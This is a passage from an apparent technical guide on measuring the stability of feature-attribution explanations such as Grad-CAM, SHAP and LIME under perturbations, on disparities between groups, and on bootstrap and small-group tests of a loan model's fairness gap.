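| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.072 | 0.332 | 0.368 | 0.320 |

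Grad-CAM came first for every combination of network and dataset. But very few pairs survived the filter for three of the five perturbations:

| Perturbation | Average share of pairs with the same predicted class |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 34.5% |
| Rotation by 15 degrees | 30.9% |
| JPEG compression | 1.0% |
| Brightness raised by half | 0.8% |
| Shift of 20 pixels | 0.1% |

The ranking therefore mostly reflects the results for noise and rotation. For the other perturbations, the few remaining images are those on which the network's prediction was hardest to change, and their explanations may also be unusually stable.

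A shift of 20 pixels should not change a good classifier's answer for as many as 999 in 1,000 photographs, so the set-up is open to question. For the COCO photographs, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar replaced each network's last layer with a new one for 80 classes but did no fine-tuning. That would leave the new layer with random weights, so the attributions would explain meaningless predictions.

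The survival rates are also inconsistent. The average for ImageNet is 63.3%, but the highest rates for each of the five perturbations, on any network and dataset, average only 41%. The smallest number of surviving pairs in any test is reported as 553, but the highest rate for shifted images is 0.6%, or 240 of the 40,000 ImageNet images. Until someone resolves these conflicts, the ranking of the methods is more credible than the exact scores.

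### Medical scans

Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues at the University of Genoa tested ten explanation methods and eight networks on skin lesions, retinal scans and chest X-rays in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*. In one test, an attack on 100 images per method reduced the importance of the top features without changing the predicted class. The attack changed no pixel by more than 2 of 255 brightness levels. The other test degraded every test image in ordinary ways, with lower contrast, JPEG compression or speckle noise.

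They measured structural similarity, the Euclidean distance between maps, and an agreement score that averages each pixel with its neighbors before comparing where the importance lies. These are the results for skin lesions and the network ResNet-50, with Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, on the left of each pair and SmoothGrad on the right:

| Perturbation | Agreement (higher is better) | Structural similarity (higher is better) | Distance (lower is better) |
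|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.62 / 0.78 | 0.53 / 0.62 | 50.1 / 9.5 |
| Lower contrast | 0.94 / 0.77 | 0.95 / 0.62 | 9.3 / 9.5 |
| JPEG compression | 0.83 / 0.77 | 0.78 / 0.61 | 25.9 / 9.6 |
| Speckle noise | 0.83 / 0.75 | 0.78 / 0.61 | 25.3 / 9.6 |

SmoothGrad scores best on every measure under attack. Under ordinary damage, Grad-CAM++ scores best on agreement and structural similarity, but SmoothGrad has the smaller distance for compression and speckle noise.

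SmoothGrad's figures are almost the same in every row, even though the perturbations are very different. This is probably because SmoothGrad adds fresh random noise each time it runs, so two maps of the same unchanged image would also differ. If that difference is around 9.5, SmoothGrad's figures mainly measure its own sampling noise, and averaging over a larger number of noisy copies would make the method look more stable. Running it twice on the unchanged images would show whether this is the case.

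The results for ordinary damage also appear to include images whose predicted class changed. ResNet-50's accuracy on skin lesions fell from 0.91 to 0.77 after compression and to 0.73 with speckle noise, so the prediction must have changed for at least 14% and 18% of the images, respectively. For those images, the explanation should change too. Lower contrast is the comparison least affected by this problem, since accuracy stayed at 0.90.

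### Tabular data

Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, retrained models on different random samples of the same data and checked whether the most important features stayed the same. They tested 14 ways of ranking features, using 100 random splits of each dataset. For methods that explain single predictions, they added up the attributions over the training set. One of their measures averages the overlap between rankings for the top feature, the top two, the top three and so on.

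No method was consistently the most stable. On one set of DNA data, permutation importance for a random forest, which shuffles a feature's values and records the effect on the predictions, scored above 0.9 while every other method scored below 0.3. Other methods led on other datasets. Gan and colleagues also found no general link between a model's accuracy and the stability of its feature ranking, so a bank can't assume its most accurate model has the most dependable explanations. But their test changes the model as well as the data and leaves out LIME, so it is weak evidence about how a typing error would affect one applicant's explanation.

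Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, kept the models fixed. They compared the SHAP values of random forests and XGBoost on phishing web addresses and three collections of network traffic. Their attack, ZOO, estimates a gradient by changing one feature at a time, and it could move each feature by up to 0.3 standard deviations. If $\bar D(\epsilon)$ is the average change in the SHAP values when features can move by up to $\epsilon$, their Explainability Stability Index is

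$$\text{ESI} = 1 - \frac{1}{\epsilon_{\max}} \int_0^{\epsilon_{\max}} \frac{\bar D(\epsilon)}{\bar D(\epsilon_{\max})}\, d\epsilon$$

| Data | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | 0.287 | 0.111 |
| UNSW-NB15 (network traffic) | 0.142 | 0.068 |
| NF-ToN-IoT (connected devices) | 0.214 | 0.159 |
| HIKARI-2021 (encrypted traffic) | 0.140 | 0.056 |

On the phishing data, XGBoost's accuracy averaged 0.980 under this attack, compared with 0.981 without it. Its SHAP values still changed, so a security analyst could see a different explanation for the same alert.

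The index is a poor way to compare the two models because it divides each model's changes by that model's own largest change. If the change grows in proportion to $\epsilon$, the index is 0.5 however far the SHAP values move. With the study's ten evenly spaced values of $\epsilon$, and as long as larger perturbations never have smaller effects, the lowest possible index is about 0.056, which occurs when the smallest perturbation has as much effect as the largest. XGBoost's 0.056 on encrypted traffic therefore means that moving features by 0.033 standard deviations had as much effect as moving them by 0.3, but it doesn't show how large that effect was.

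Rajhans and Khawarev recommend the index for studying one model at a time. When they repeated the test with five random seeds on the connected-device data, the gap between the models was 0.025 ± 0.082, which is inconclusive. The raw changes in SHAP values can't be compared directly between the models, because they are in log-odds for XGBoost and in probabilities for the random forest. The attack was also not constrained to produce realistic traffic.

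### Why the rankings disagree

Coarse maps have an advantage in most image tests. In the photograph study, Grad-CAM's map had 7 by 7 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels. Rotating a picture by 15 degrees moves a point 80 pixels from the center by about 21 pixels, less than the width of a cell. The Grad-CAM map therefore looks much the same, but the fine detail in the integrated gradients map no longer lines up with the original. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar did not rotate the second map back before comparing, so even a method that followed the object perfectly would have received a lower score.

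Coarseness also reduces noise. If the attributions of the 1,024 pixels in a cell changed independently, their average would change only one thirty-second as much as a single pixel's attribution. But a coarse map can't show which detail within a cell mattered, so a radiologist looking for a small lesion might reasonably prefer a less stable map with more detail.

The choice of measure can change which explanation method ranks higher. Repetto and colleagues tested LibraGrad and AttnLRP, two methods made for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. After JPEG compression of the skin images, LibraGrad scored higher than AttnLRP on agreement for the standard transformer (0.79 to 0.59) but lower on structural similarity (0.42 to 0.76). Methods that highlight large areas also tend to score worse on distance, because their maps contain more bright pixels that can change.

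The photograph study converts each rank correlation $\rho$ to $(\rho + 1)/2$, which can make a bad result look better because unrelated rankings score 0.5. The score of 0.603 for integrated gradients corresponds to an ordinary correlation of only 0.21, and LIME's 0.582 corresponds to 0.16. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar overstate the result for integrated gradients when they describe the order of importance as largely preserved.

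Results also depend on the model. When Repetto and colleagues attacked plain gradients on skin images, the agreement score was 0.75 for ResNet-50 but 0.49 for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. A published ranking is therefore a reason to include a method in a test, but a tester still has to compare methods on the model and data being tested.

### Differences between groups of people

A bank's explanations could be stable on average but unstable for one group of applicants. Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, proposed the first framework for checking this. They added random noise to every feature of a person's record five times, averaged the change in the attribution, and compared the averages for two groups. They tested six explanation methods on a logistic regression and a small neural network, using data on German borrowers and school students,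 grouped by sex, and on criminal defendants (COMPAS), grouped by race.

The gap was statistically significant in 5 of 36 tests, and 4 of those 5 came from COMPAS. In each test, Dai and colleagues compared only five averages per group, one from each random split of the data. The smallest p-value possible with so few averages is 2/252, or 0.008. All four COMPAS results reached it because every average for one group was higher than every average for the other. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 36 such tests, so the COMPAS results probably reflect a real difference. But the p-values overstate the evidence because the five splits reuse many of the same people.

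Gaps between groups were much more common in language models. In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) applied six explanation methods to five models, including the older BERT and GPT-2. One dataset had 1,610 sentence pairs that differed only in gendered words such as "she" and "he". The researchers looked for the small input change that altered each attribution most. In 85% of runs, the results for male and female sentences differed significantly and by at least 0.2 standard deviations, although the models predicted about equally well for both.

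The task in that dataset was to identify gender, so the words that differed were the ones that determined the answer. The share of such gaps fell to 42% for recognising stereotypes and 45% for COMPAS records rewritten as text. A difference of 0.2 standard deviations is also small. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a random sentence from the less stable group would have a less stable explanation than one from the other group only about 56% of the time.

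Comparing men with women, or one race with another, can miss a problem that affects only Black women. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *MESD*, therefore measure stability for every combination of protected attributes. Their method, Multi-category Explanation Stability Disparity, works as follows:

1. Combine the SHAP and LIME attributions for each person.
2. Add noise to the record, replace some features with a baseline value, and recompute the attribution. A person's stability is the average of $1/(1 + \text{distance})$, so 1 means no change.
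3. Average the stability within each group, separately for people with each true outcome.
4. Pull the averages of small groups towards the average for everyone with the same outcome.
5. Combine the gaps between pairs of groups, giving weight only to pairs that include a group with very low stability.

On data about reoffending, explanation stability for an ordinary neural network was 0.73, 0.85, 0.88 and 0.88 across the four combinations of race and gender. When Popoola and Sheppard chose the model's settings to improve accuracy, demographic parity and MESD together, the lowest stability rose to 0.89 and the highest to 0.92. This is encouraging, but the overall MESD score is hard to trust because the ordinary network's standard deviation across five runs (0.0293) was larger than its score (0.0156).

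The last step can also produce a score of zero however large the gap between groups is. The formula gives each pair of groups a risk that depends only on the less stable group, then gives weight only to pairs whose risk is above a threshold. With four groups, three of the six pairs include the least stable group, and all three share the highest risk. If the threshold is set to mark off the riskiest tenth of pairs, it equals that highest risk, so no pair is above it and the score is zero. The stability of each group is more informative than this score.

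### How group size and model error could create a gap

A small group can appear to have unstable explanations by chance. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026), which studies whether explanations match human reasoning, gives the variance of a group's average as $\sigma^2 / n$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of individual scores and $n$ is the size of the group. It also notes that small groups strongly affect the largest gap. For example, if individual stabilities have a standard deviation of 0.2, the highest and lowest averages among eight groups of 25 people will typically differ by about 0.11, even if all the groups are truly equal.

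Step 4 of MESD is meant to reduce this problem. It replaces a group's average $S$ with

$$\frac{n}{n + \lambda} S + \frac{\lambda}{n + \lambda} \bar S$$

where $\bar S$ is the average for everyone with the same outcome and $\lambda$ is a number the tester chooses. In the reoffending data, the smallest group had a stability of 0.65 before this correction, while the others had 0.72 to 0.75. If $\bar S$ were 0.73 and the group had exactly $\lambda$ members, the correction would raise 0.65 to 0.69. It would do so whether the gap was noise or real, so it can hide unstable explanations in the small groups that MESD is supposed to protect. A tester should report the uncorrected averages and the group sizes too.

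Group size can also cause a real gap. A model trained on few members of a group may overfit their records, so its output changes erratically between similar people, and an accurate explanation will change with it. Testing more people gives a better estimate of this gap but doesn't remove it. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) also lists a mismatch between the explanation method and the model as a cause of unequal explanations. For example, LIME's linear approximation could fit the model well for one group and badly for another.

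A group with higher error does not always get different explanations. *Beyond Predictive Fairness* (2026) studied software that screens for diabetic eye disease and found that accuracy varied between ethnic groups, while average attribution patterns were very similar. It found no significant link between the two. The study compared groups but did not perturb the images, so error and instability could still be linked.

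Even a model that applies the same linear rule to everyone can produce a gap. In a logistic regression with weights $w$ and predicted probability $p$, the gradient of the probability is $p(1-p)w$. A small change $\delta$ in the input alters that gradient by approximately

$$p(1-p)(1-2p)\,(w \cdot \delta)\,w$$

The factor in front has an absolute value of about 0.096 at $p = 0.8$ and 0.0097 at $p = 0.99$. Explanations would therefore appear about ten times less stable for a group whose predictions are mostly near 0.8 than for a group near 0.99. This probably caused two of the five gaps that Dai and colleagues found, because both involved plain gradients of a logistic regression. The gradient of the log-odds is $w$ for everyone, so explaining the log-odds would remove those gaps. For other models, a tester can compare people with similar predicted probabilities, then shuffle the group labels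 many times to see how often chance produces a gap as large as the one observed.

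## Finding the cause of an unstable attribution

When an attribution changes after a small perturbation, the cause may be random sampling, the explanation method or the model. A bank can reduce sampling noise by drawing more samples. But if its model really does treat two nearly identical applicants differently, a steadier explanation would mislead them. The checks work best in this order, because each one is hard to interpret without the ones before it:

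1. Explain the same unchanged input several times.
2. Test the explanation method in a setting where the model cannot be to blame.
3. Run other explanation methods on the same pairs of inputs.
4. Examine the model.

### Repeating the explanation on an unchanged input

To check whether the explanation method itself is unstable, a tester can run it repeatedly on the same input. Gradients, integrated gradients and TreeSHAP normally return the same attribution every time, so this check is quick for them, but LIME and sampled SHAP vary between runs. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, explained one refused loan application twice, with the same neural network and the same data. The top three reasons in the first run were the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. In the second, they were savings, checking account status and credit history. If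 a tester had corrected a typing error between the two runs, they would have wrongly concluded that the correction changed the reasons.

SHAP was run five times per record, each time with a fresh reference dataset of 100 people. On a large set of credit records, the most important feature differed in 42.9% of the comparisons between two runs. The Euclidean distances between the same attributions almost never exceeded the benchmark for random disagreement, so a tester who measured only distance would have missed the problem. Attributions for high-confidence predictions were not reliably more stable.

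These records have ten features, which gives 1,024 subsets, and the software evaluated all of them. The variation should therefore come almost entirely from the choice of the 100 people. Using the same 100 people for the original and the changed record removes that variation from the comparison.

Where the randomness remains, the tester has to subtract it, and squared distances are the right quantity to subtract. Let $D^2$ be the mean squared distance between runs on the original input and runs on the changed one. Let $W^2$ and $W'^2$ be the mean squared distances between two runs on the original and between two runs on the changed input. If the runs are independent, the distance between the two average attributions is

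$$\lVert \bar\phi(x') - \bar\phi(x) \rVert = \sqrt{D^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(W^2 + W'^2\right)}$$

Suppose repeated runs typically differ by 0.05 and the attributions before and after a perturbation differ by 0.06. The perturbation then moved the attributions by $\sqrt{0.0036 - 0.0025}$, or about 0.033, rather than the 0.01 that simple subtraction gives. If the number under the root is zero or negative, the test has detected no effect. Overlap scores have no such formula, so the tester should compare the overlap before and after the perturbation with the overlap between repeated runs.

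Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, offer a way to tell which parts of a ranking are reliable. They run the method 50 times on one input and estimate the distribution of each feature's scores. The distance between two features with distributions $p$ and $q$ is

$$d(p, q) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p, q)}{\int \max(p, q)}$$

The distance between two features' score distributions is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The ranking is $k$-stable if $k$ is the length of the longest sequence of top features in which neighbors are at least 0.9 apart. If the scores follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, a distance of 0.9 means the averages are 2.67 standard deviations apart. A single run would then put the two features in the wrong order about 3% of the time, if their errors are independent.

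With a random forest, SHAP's scores were practically identical between runs on two of the four datasets. They varied more on the heart disease and mobile phone datasets, where LIME's $k$ equalled or exceeded SHAP's for 36% and 16% of the records, respectively.

This distance compares two features of one record, but a tester can also use it to compare one feature's scores before and after a perturbation. Estimates from a few dozen runs never match exactly, so the tester can get a baseline by splitting the runs on the original record in half and measuring the distance between the halves.

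Conti and colleagues point out that a low $k$ doesn't prove that a method is bad, because two equally important features can never be separated. Repeatable results can also be misleading. Hwang and colleagues found that summarizing the reference data by cluster averages made SHAP much more repeatable, but for a decision tree on the credit records, 89% of the resulting explanations had a top three that differed from the one based on the full data by more than their threshold. When they used 100 randomly chosen people as the reference data, only 6% did.

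### Testing the method without the model's influence

Tang, Chen and Ji (2022), in *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy*, tried to isolate the explanation method by leaving the text alone and adding noise to the model's output probabilities. If $P_k$ is the probability of class $k$ and $\varepsilon_k$ is random noise, LIME or SHAP receives

$$\tilde P_k = \frac{P_k + \varepsilon_k}{1 + \sum_j \varepsilon_j}$$

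For comparison, they added noise to the numerical codes that represent the words, choosing the amounts so that this noise and the noise in the probabilities reduced accuracy about equally. They tested three networks on four collections of text. Increasing the noise in the codes changed the rankings more, but noise in the probabilities did not change them at all. They concluded that the model is the main source of unstable explanations.

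That result is too good to be plausible. The strongest noise had a standard deviation of 1, the full range of a probability. LIME used 200 altered copies of each text, so separate noise on each copy would have given each word's weight a random error of about 0.14. In a 19-word sentence whose words together raise the probability by 0.9, the weights average only 0.047, so an error that large would have scrambled the rankings.

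The likely explanation is that all copies of a text shared the same noise. The formula then adds one constant to every probability and divides by another. The added constant doesn't affect the weights, and the division rescales them all equally. As long as the divisor is positive, the ranking cannot change, however fragile the method is. A useful test would give each query its own noise, at a realistic size.

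Tang and colleagues also simulated the equations that LIME solves and calculated their condition number, which limits how much a relative error in the probabilities can grow. For 20-word texts it was between 5 and 7, so a 1% error in the probabilities could become an error of up to about 7% in the weights. This supports their conclusion for short texts, but the longest simulated texts had 40 words, while the film reviews in their main experiment averaged 268. With 200 copies and more than 200 words, LIME has more unknowns than equations, so the weights depend on how it penalizes large or numerous weights.

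A simpler check is to explain a linear model fitted to the same data. A linear model gives each feature the same weight for every input, so a large jump in the attribution must come from the method. LIME and SHAP passed this check in Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's two-feature example.

A method can also fail when the model's predictions do not change at all. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, add the same constant $m$ to every input and correct for it inside the network. If a unit in the first layer computes $w^\top x + b$, they replace $b$ with $b - w^\top m$, and then

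$$w^\top (x + m) + (b - w^\top m) = w^\top x + b$$

Every prediction and every gradient stays the same. Only the coding of the data has changed, as when a bank starts recording income relative to the average. Take the earlier score of 0.01 times income minus 0.02 times debt, in thousands, for an applicant who earns 40 and owes 10:

| How the bank records income | Applicant's income | Constant in the model | Score | Gradient for income | Gradient times input |
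|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In thousands | 40 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| In thousands, minus the average of 45 | −5 | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.01 | −0.05 |

Under gradient times input, income goes from counting strongly in the applicant's favor to counting against them, although the bank has treated the applicant exactly the same.

Kindermans and colleagues ran the test on handwritten digits by shifting the pixel values from the range [0, 1] to [−1, 0]. Plain gradients passed, while gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation failed. Integrated gradients failed with a baseline of zero but passed with a black image, because the value for black shifted from 0 to −1 along with the data. SmoothGrad passed or failed depending on which method's results it averaged. When the shift was a checkerboard pattern instead of a single value for all pixels, integrated gradients failed even with the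 black baseline.

When integrated gradients fails, the tester is arguably at fault for not shifting the baseline along with the input. Adding $m$ to both leaves the difference $x - x'$ and the gradients along the path unchanged, so the attribution cannot change. A baseline of zero means "no income" under the first coding and "average income" under the second, so keeping it at zero compares the input with a different reference point. Gradient times input has no baseline to adjust, so its failures come from the method itself.

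### Running several methods on the same pairs

Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, argue that nobody should call a model's explanations stable after testing a single method. They compared heat maps of chest X-rays before and after fine-tuning, a further round of training, so their study is about changes to the model rather than the input. They used only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both times. The table shows the average Jaccard overlap between the highlighted areas for two relatives of Grad-CAM:

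| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 looked most stable with LayerCAM, while DenseNet201 looked most stable with Grad-CAM++. For COVID-19 images, InceptionV3's overlap was 0.720 with LayerCAM and 0.404 with Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting describe this as a complete reversal, which overstates it because ResNet50V2 ranks last with both methods. Still, switching between two closely related methods was enough to change which network ranked first.

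To find the cause, the tester should compare methods that work in different ways. Gradients, SmoothGrad and gradient times input all rely on the gradient near the input, so agreement between them adds little evidence. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and SHAP are a better set. If the attributions from all three change much more than they do between repeat runs on the same input, the model is more likely the cause. If only one method's attributions change that much, the tester should examine how that method works but should not assume it is wrong, since the gradient of $\max(2a, 3b)$ can jump after a small input change and still be correct.

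Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements between methods to five choices: how the method represents a missing feature, the baseline, the path from baseline to input, the kind of altered inputs it generates, and the rule for passing credit back through a network. A tester can change each choice that applies to the method, one at a time, to see which one the instability depends on. For example, if SHAP values jump when the software fills in missing features from similar people but not when it fills them in from everyone, the tester should look for strongly correlated columns.

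### How a model makes attributions unstable

The tester can quickly examine a model by computing its output and gradient at, say, 50 points on the line between the original and the changed input. A gradual change in the gradient indicates a smooth bend, while a sudden change indicates a kink. For a model made of decision trees, they can look for steps in the output instead.

Dombrowski and colleagues use geometry to explain why the gradient changes direction. All the inputs that give the same output form a surface, like a contour line on a map, and the gradient is always perpendicular to it. A perturbation that leaves the output unchanged moves the input along this surface. If the gradient points in a very different direction after a short move, the surface must be sharply curved.

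Let $n$ be the gradient scaled to length 1, and $d_g(p, p_0)$ the shortest distance between two inputs measured along the surface. Then

$$\lVert n(p) - n(p_0) \rVert \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d_g(p, p_0) \le \beta\, C\, d_g(p, p_0)$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature nearby and $C$ depends on the network's weights. The theorem is for networks with softplus units instead of ReLUs, and $\beta$ sets their sharpness. It also requires that the gradient's length stay above some positive minimum and that the nearby part of the surface be in one piece. ReLU networks have kinks where the curvature is infinite, so for them the theorem gives no limit.

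For $\max(2a, 3b)$, the inputs with an output of 3.03 form a right-angled corner at (1.515, 1.01). Moving around the corner from (1.50, 1.01) to (1.515, 1.00) covers a distance of 0.025 along the contour and turns the gradient by 90 degrees, which changes $n$ by 1.41. In the smoothed version with $\beta = 10$, the maximum curvature is about 18, so a move of the same length can change $n$ by at most 0.44. With $\beta = 1$, the limit is 0.04.

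The gradient is unstable here but correct. At the first point, a small increase in $a$ has no effect on the output, and at the second, a small increase in $b$ has none. A model like this would result if a bank judged couples only by the stronger partner's finances. When the partners are nearly equal, a small correction changes whose finances matter.

SHAP and other methods that work by removing features depend on the model in a different way. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove that

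$$\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert \le g \cdot h \cdot \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

where $g$ depends on the model and on how the method fills in removed features, and $h$ on how it combines the results:

| Choice | Factor |
|---|---|
| Fill in from a fixed baseline, or from the data regardless of the known features | $g = L$ |
| Fill in from the data, given the known features | $g = L + 2BM$ |
| Combine with Shapley values, or by removing one feature at a time | $h = 2\sqrt{d}$ |
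| Combine by averaging the outputs in which a feature is present | $h = \sqrt{d}$ |

The theorem has three assumptions:

1. The output never changes by more than $L$ times the distance the input moves.
2. The output always lies between $-B$ and $B$.
3. When the known features move by some distance, the probability distribution of the missing ones changes by at most $M$ times that distance. The measure of change is total variation, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

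Only the second row of the table needs the third assumption.

The factor for Shapley values is $2\sqrt{d}$. With a fixed baseline, the model's output for each incomplete input changes by at most $L \lVert x - x' \rVert$. A Shapley value is a weighted average of differences between two such outputs, so it changes by at most twice that amount. Combining $d$ of these changes into one Euclidean distance multiplies the limit by $\sqrt{d}$.

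For $\max(2a, 3b)$, $L$ is 3 and $d$ is 2, so the bound on the change in the Shapley values is 8.5 times the distance moved, compared with the true maximum of 3.2. The bound is much looser for large inputs, since $2\sqrt{d}$ is 776 for a color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Lin and colleagues accept that their bounds are often too conservative. The theorem gives no finite limit for decision trees, because their output jumps at every threshold, so no finite $L$ exists.

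A gradient is stable only if the model's slope changes slowly, whereas Shapley values with a fixed baseline are stable as long as the model's output changes slowly. At a corner, the slope changes abruptly but the output doesn't, so the gradient jumps while the Shapley values change only slightly.

The filter on predictions does not fully protect SHAP, because it checks only the output for the complete input. In the move around the corner, that output stays at 3.03, but the output for $a$ alone rises from 3.00 to 3.03 and the output for $b$ alone falls from 3.03 to 3.00.

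Filling in features realistically adds the term $2BM$ to $L$. If income and spending are closely related, a small change in the known income also changes the spending values that the software fills in. For two standardized, normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.9, the formula that Lin and colleagues give for $M$ comes to 1.5, which adds 3.1 to $L$ when the output is a probability. At a correlation of 0.99, it adds 10. The effect is even more extreme for columns that software calculates from others, such as a loan-to-income ratio.

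Lin and colleagues also trained networks with increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights that tends to make a network less steep. Shapley attributions for wine quality and handwritten digits became more stable as the penalty grew. This is better evidence that models cause instability than the output-probability study provides, because here only the model's training changed.

### Should an explanation be steadier than its model?

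Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe an image classifier that relies on the object in every image and also on background noise in some images. They think the right explanation depends on its purpose. Someone debugging the classifier needs to see the noise, since it affects the output. Someone who wants to understand both the classifier and the object needs to see the parts that matter consistently, so the explanation may have to be more stable than the model.

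Averaging the gradients on the two sides of the corner gives (1, 1.5) at both points, which is perfectly stable. At (1.50, 1.01), the average predicts that raising $a$ by 0.01 will raise the output by 0.01. The ordinary gradient predicts no change, which is correct. If $a$ rises by 0.1, the output rises by 0.17, while the average predicts 0.10 and the ordinary gradient still predicts no change. The average is less accurate for small changes and more accurate for large ones, so anyone who smooths an explanation should state the size of change it is meant to describe. A bank that gives reasons for one refusal has less reason to smooth, because the applicant is entitled to the reasons that applied to that decision.

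Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, want to measure the stability of an explanation method independently of the model's. Their metric, Output Similarity-based Robustness (OSR), is the average distance between the attribution of an input and those of similar inputs. An input $\tilde x$ counts as similar if it is close to $x$ and the model gives the predicted class $y$ nearly the same raw score, or logit, $F_y$:

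$$|F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde x)| \le \delta, \qquad \lVert \tilde x - x \rVert \le \rho$$

Such images come from a generator trained separately for each picture. It is a pair of networks in which one makes images and the other is trained to distinguish them from the original. OSR ranked explanation methods in the same order for an accurate and an inaccurate network on each of three image collections. An older sensitivity measure did not, placing integrated gradients last for the accurate network on small photographs and fourth for the inaccurate one.

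The ranking of explanation methods can stay the same across networks even if the metric has not removed the model's influence. OSR uses distances without adjusting for the size of the attributions, so a method whose attributions are always ten times larger will tend to come last for every network.

The definition of similarity is also too loose. It ignores the scores of the other classes. If the predicted class's score stays at 5 while its only rival's rises from 0 to 4, the model's confidence falls from 99% to 73%, yet the two images can count as similar. Kiourti and colleagues deliberately used a high $\delta$ of 5 for the sample images they show, and a change that large would justify a different attribution.

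The printed formula for training the generator also penalizes images whose logit has fallen by less than $\delta$ and exempts those whose logit has fallen by more, which is the opposite of the definition. This may be a misprint, since the reported images stay within $\delta$.

Even a strict version of OSR would not distinguish instability caused by the explanation method from instability caused by the model. The points (1.50, 1.01) and (1.515, 1.00) are close together and have exactly the same output, so they are similar for any choice of $\delta$. The gradient still jumps between them because the model has a corner there, but OSR would count the jump against the gradient method.

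## Resampling and changing a few records to test a group fairness metric

Suppose a bank's test data contain 240 applicants who would repay a loan, 200 in group A and 40 in group B. The model approves 160 of the 200 and 30 of the 40, so the true positive rates are 80% and 75%, and the equal opportunity difference is 5 percentage points. To test how far to trust that number, an auditor can recompute it on many resampled versions of the test data. The auditor can also find the smallest number of decisions that would have to change to change whether the model passes the audit.

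### Resampling the test data

The usual form of resampling is the bootstrap:

1. Keep the model and its cutoff fixed.
2. Draw as many records as the test set contains, at random and with replacement, so that some people appear twice and others not at all.
3. Recompute the gap, keeping its sign.
4. Repeat at least a thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

For a difference between two rates, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) also has a simple formula:

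$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n_A} + \frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n_B}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{200} + \frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{40}} \approx 0.074$$

The standard error is 7.4 points, which is larger than the gap, and group B accounts for 85% of the variance. The 95% interval runs from −9.5 to 19.5 points. In about a quarter of resamples the gap will exceed 10 points, and in about another quarter group B will be ahead.

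The sign matters because sampling error alone produces gaps. If the model treated both groups equally, samples of this size would still show an average gap of 5.6 points in one direction or the other, slightly more than the bank's 5 points.

*Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of early warning systems, used 5,000 resamples and kept each method's learned parameters fixed, so its intervals reflect which people were in the test set but not what would happen after retraining. Keeping them fixed is right for auditing one finished model, but a bank that retrains regularly should resample its training data too. *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models* (2026) proposes a nested bootstrap that does this and also varies the split between training and validation data.

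*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that the bootstrap fails for very small groups. If a group has three qualified members and the model approves all of them, its rate is 100% in every resample that includes any of them, which makes the estimate look certain. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) uses a Bayesian calculation when there are fewer than 30 approvals or refusals either inside or outside the group. The calculation starts by treating all approval rates as equally likely, then updates those probabilities with the observed counts. It applies to the bank's example because group B has only 10 refusals. The interval changes only slightly, to roughly −7.5 to 21 points.

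Ferrara and colleagues also calculate when a group is too small to test. If the model refuses half of all applicants, it must refuse at least 9 members of a group of 10 before the difference is statistically significant. If it refuses 90% of all applicants, a group must have at least 35 members for the difference to be significant, even if the model refuses every member.

Their test reports a violation when the data rule out a gap of zero, but that is not enough to decide whether a model passes. The test would not report a violation for the bank's model, even though its gap could be 19 points, and it could fail a lender with millions of applicants over a gap of a tenth of a point. It is better to compare the whole interval with the largest gap the auditor will accept. If that limit is 10 points, the bank's data are inconclusive.

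More labelled data would narrow the interval, but labels can be expensive. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) audited a chest X-ray model using 500 images labelled by radiologists and 64,740 unlabelled ones. Adding the unlabelled images cut the variance of the estimated gap in true positive rates by 60.9%, about the same as having 2.6 times as many labelled images. The paper also reports a 56.3% reduction for false positive rates, but its efficiency ratio of 1.97 corresponds to a reduction of only 49%.

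### Counting the decisions that would change the verdict

One changed decision about a qualified applicant moves the approval rate by 2.5 points in group B but only 0.5 points in group A:

| Qualified applicants approved in group B | Approval rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 27 of 40 | 67.5% | 12.5 points |
| 28 of 40 | 70% | 10 points |
| 30 of 40 (observed) | 75% | 5 points |
| 32 of 40 | 80% | 0 |

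Changing two decisions in group B can double the gap or eliminate it. With a limit of 10 points, it would take three more refusals in group B or eleven more approvals in group A to make the model fail. The standard error is 7.4 points, or about three decisions in group B, so sampling error could easily change whether the model passes.

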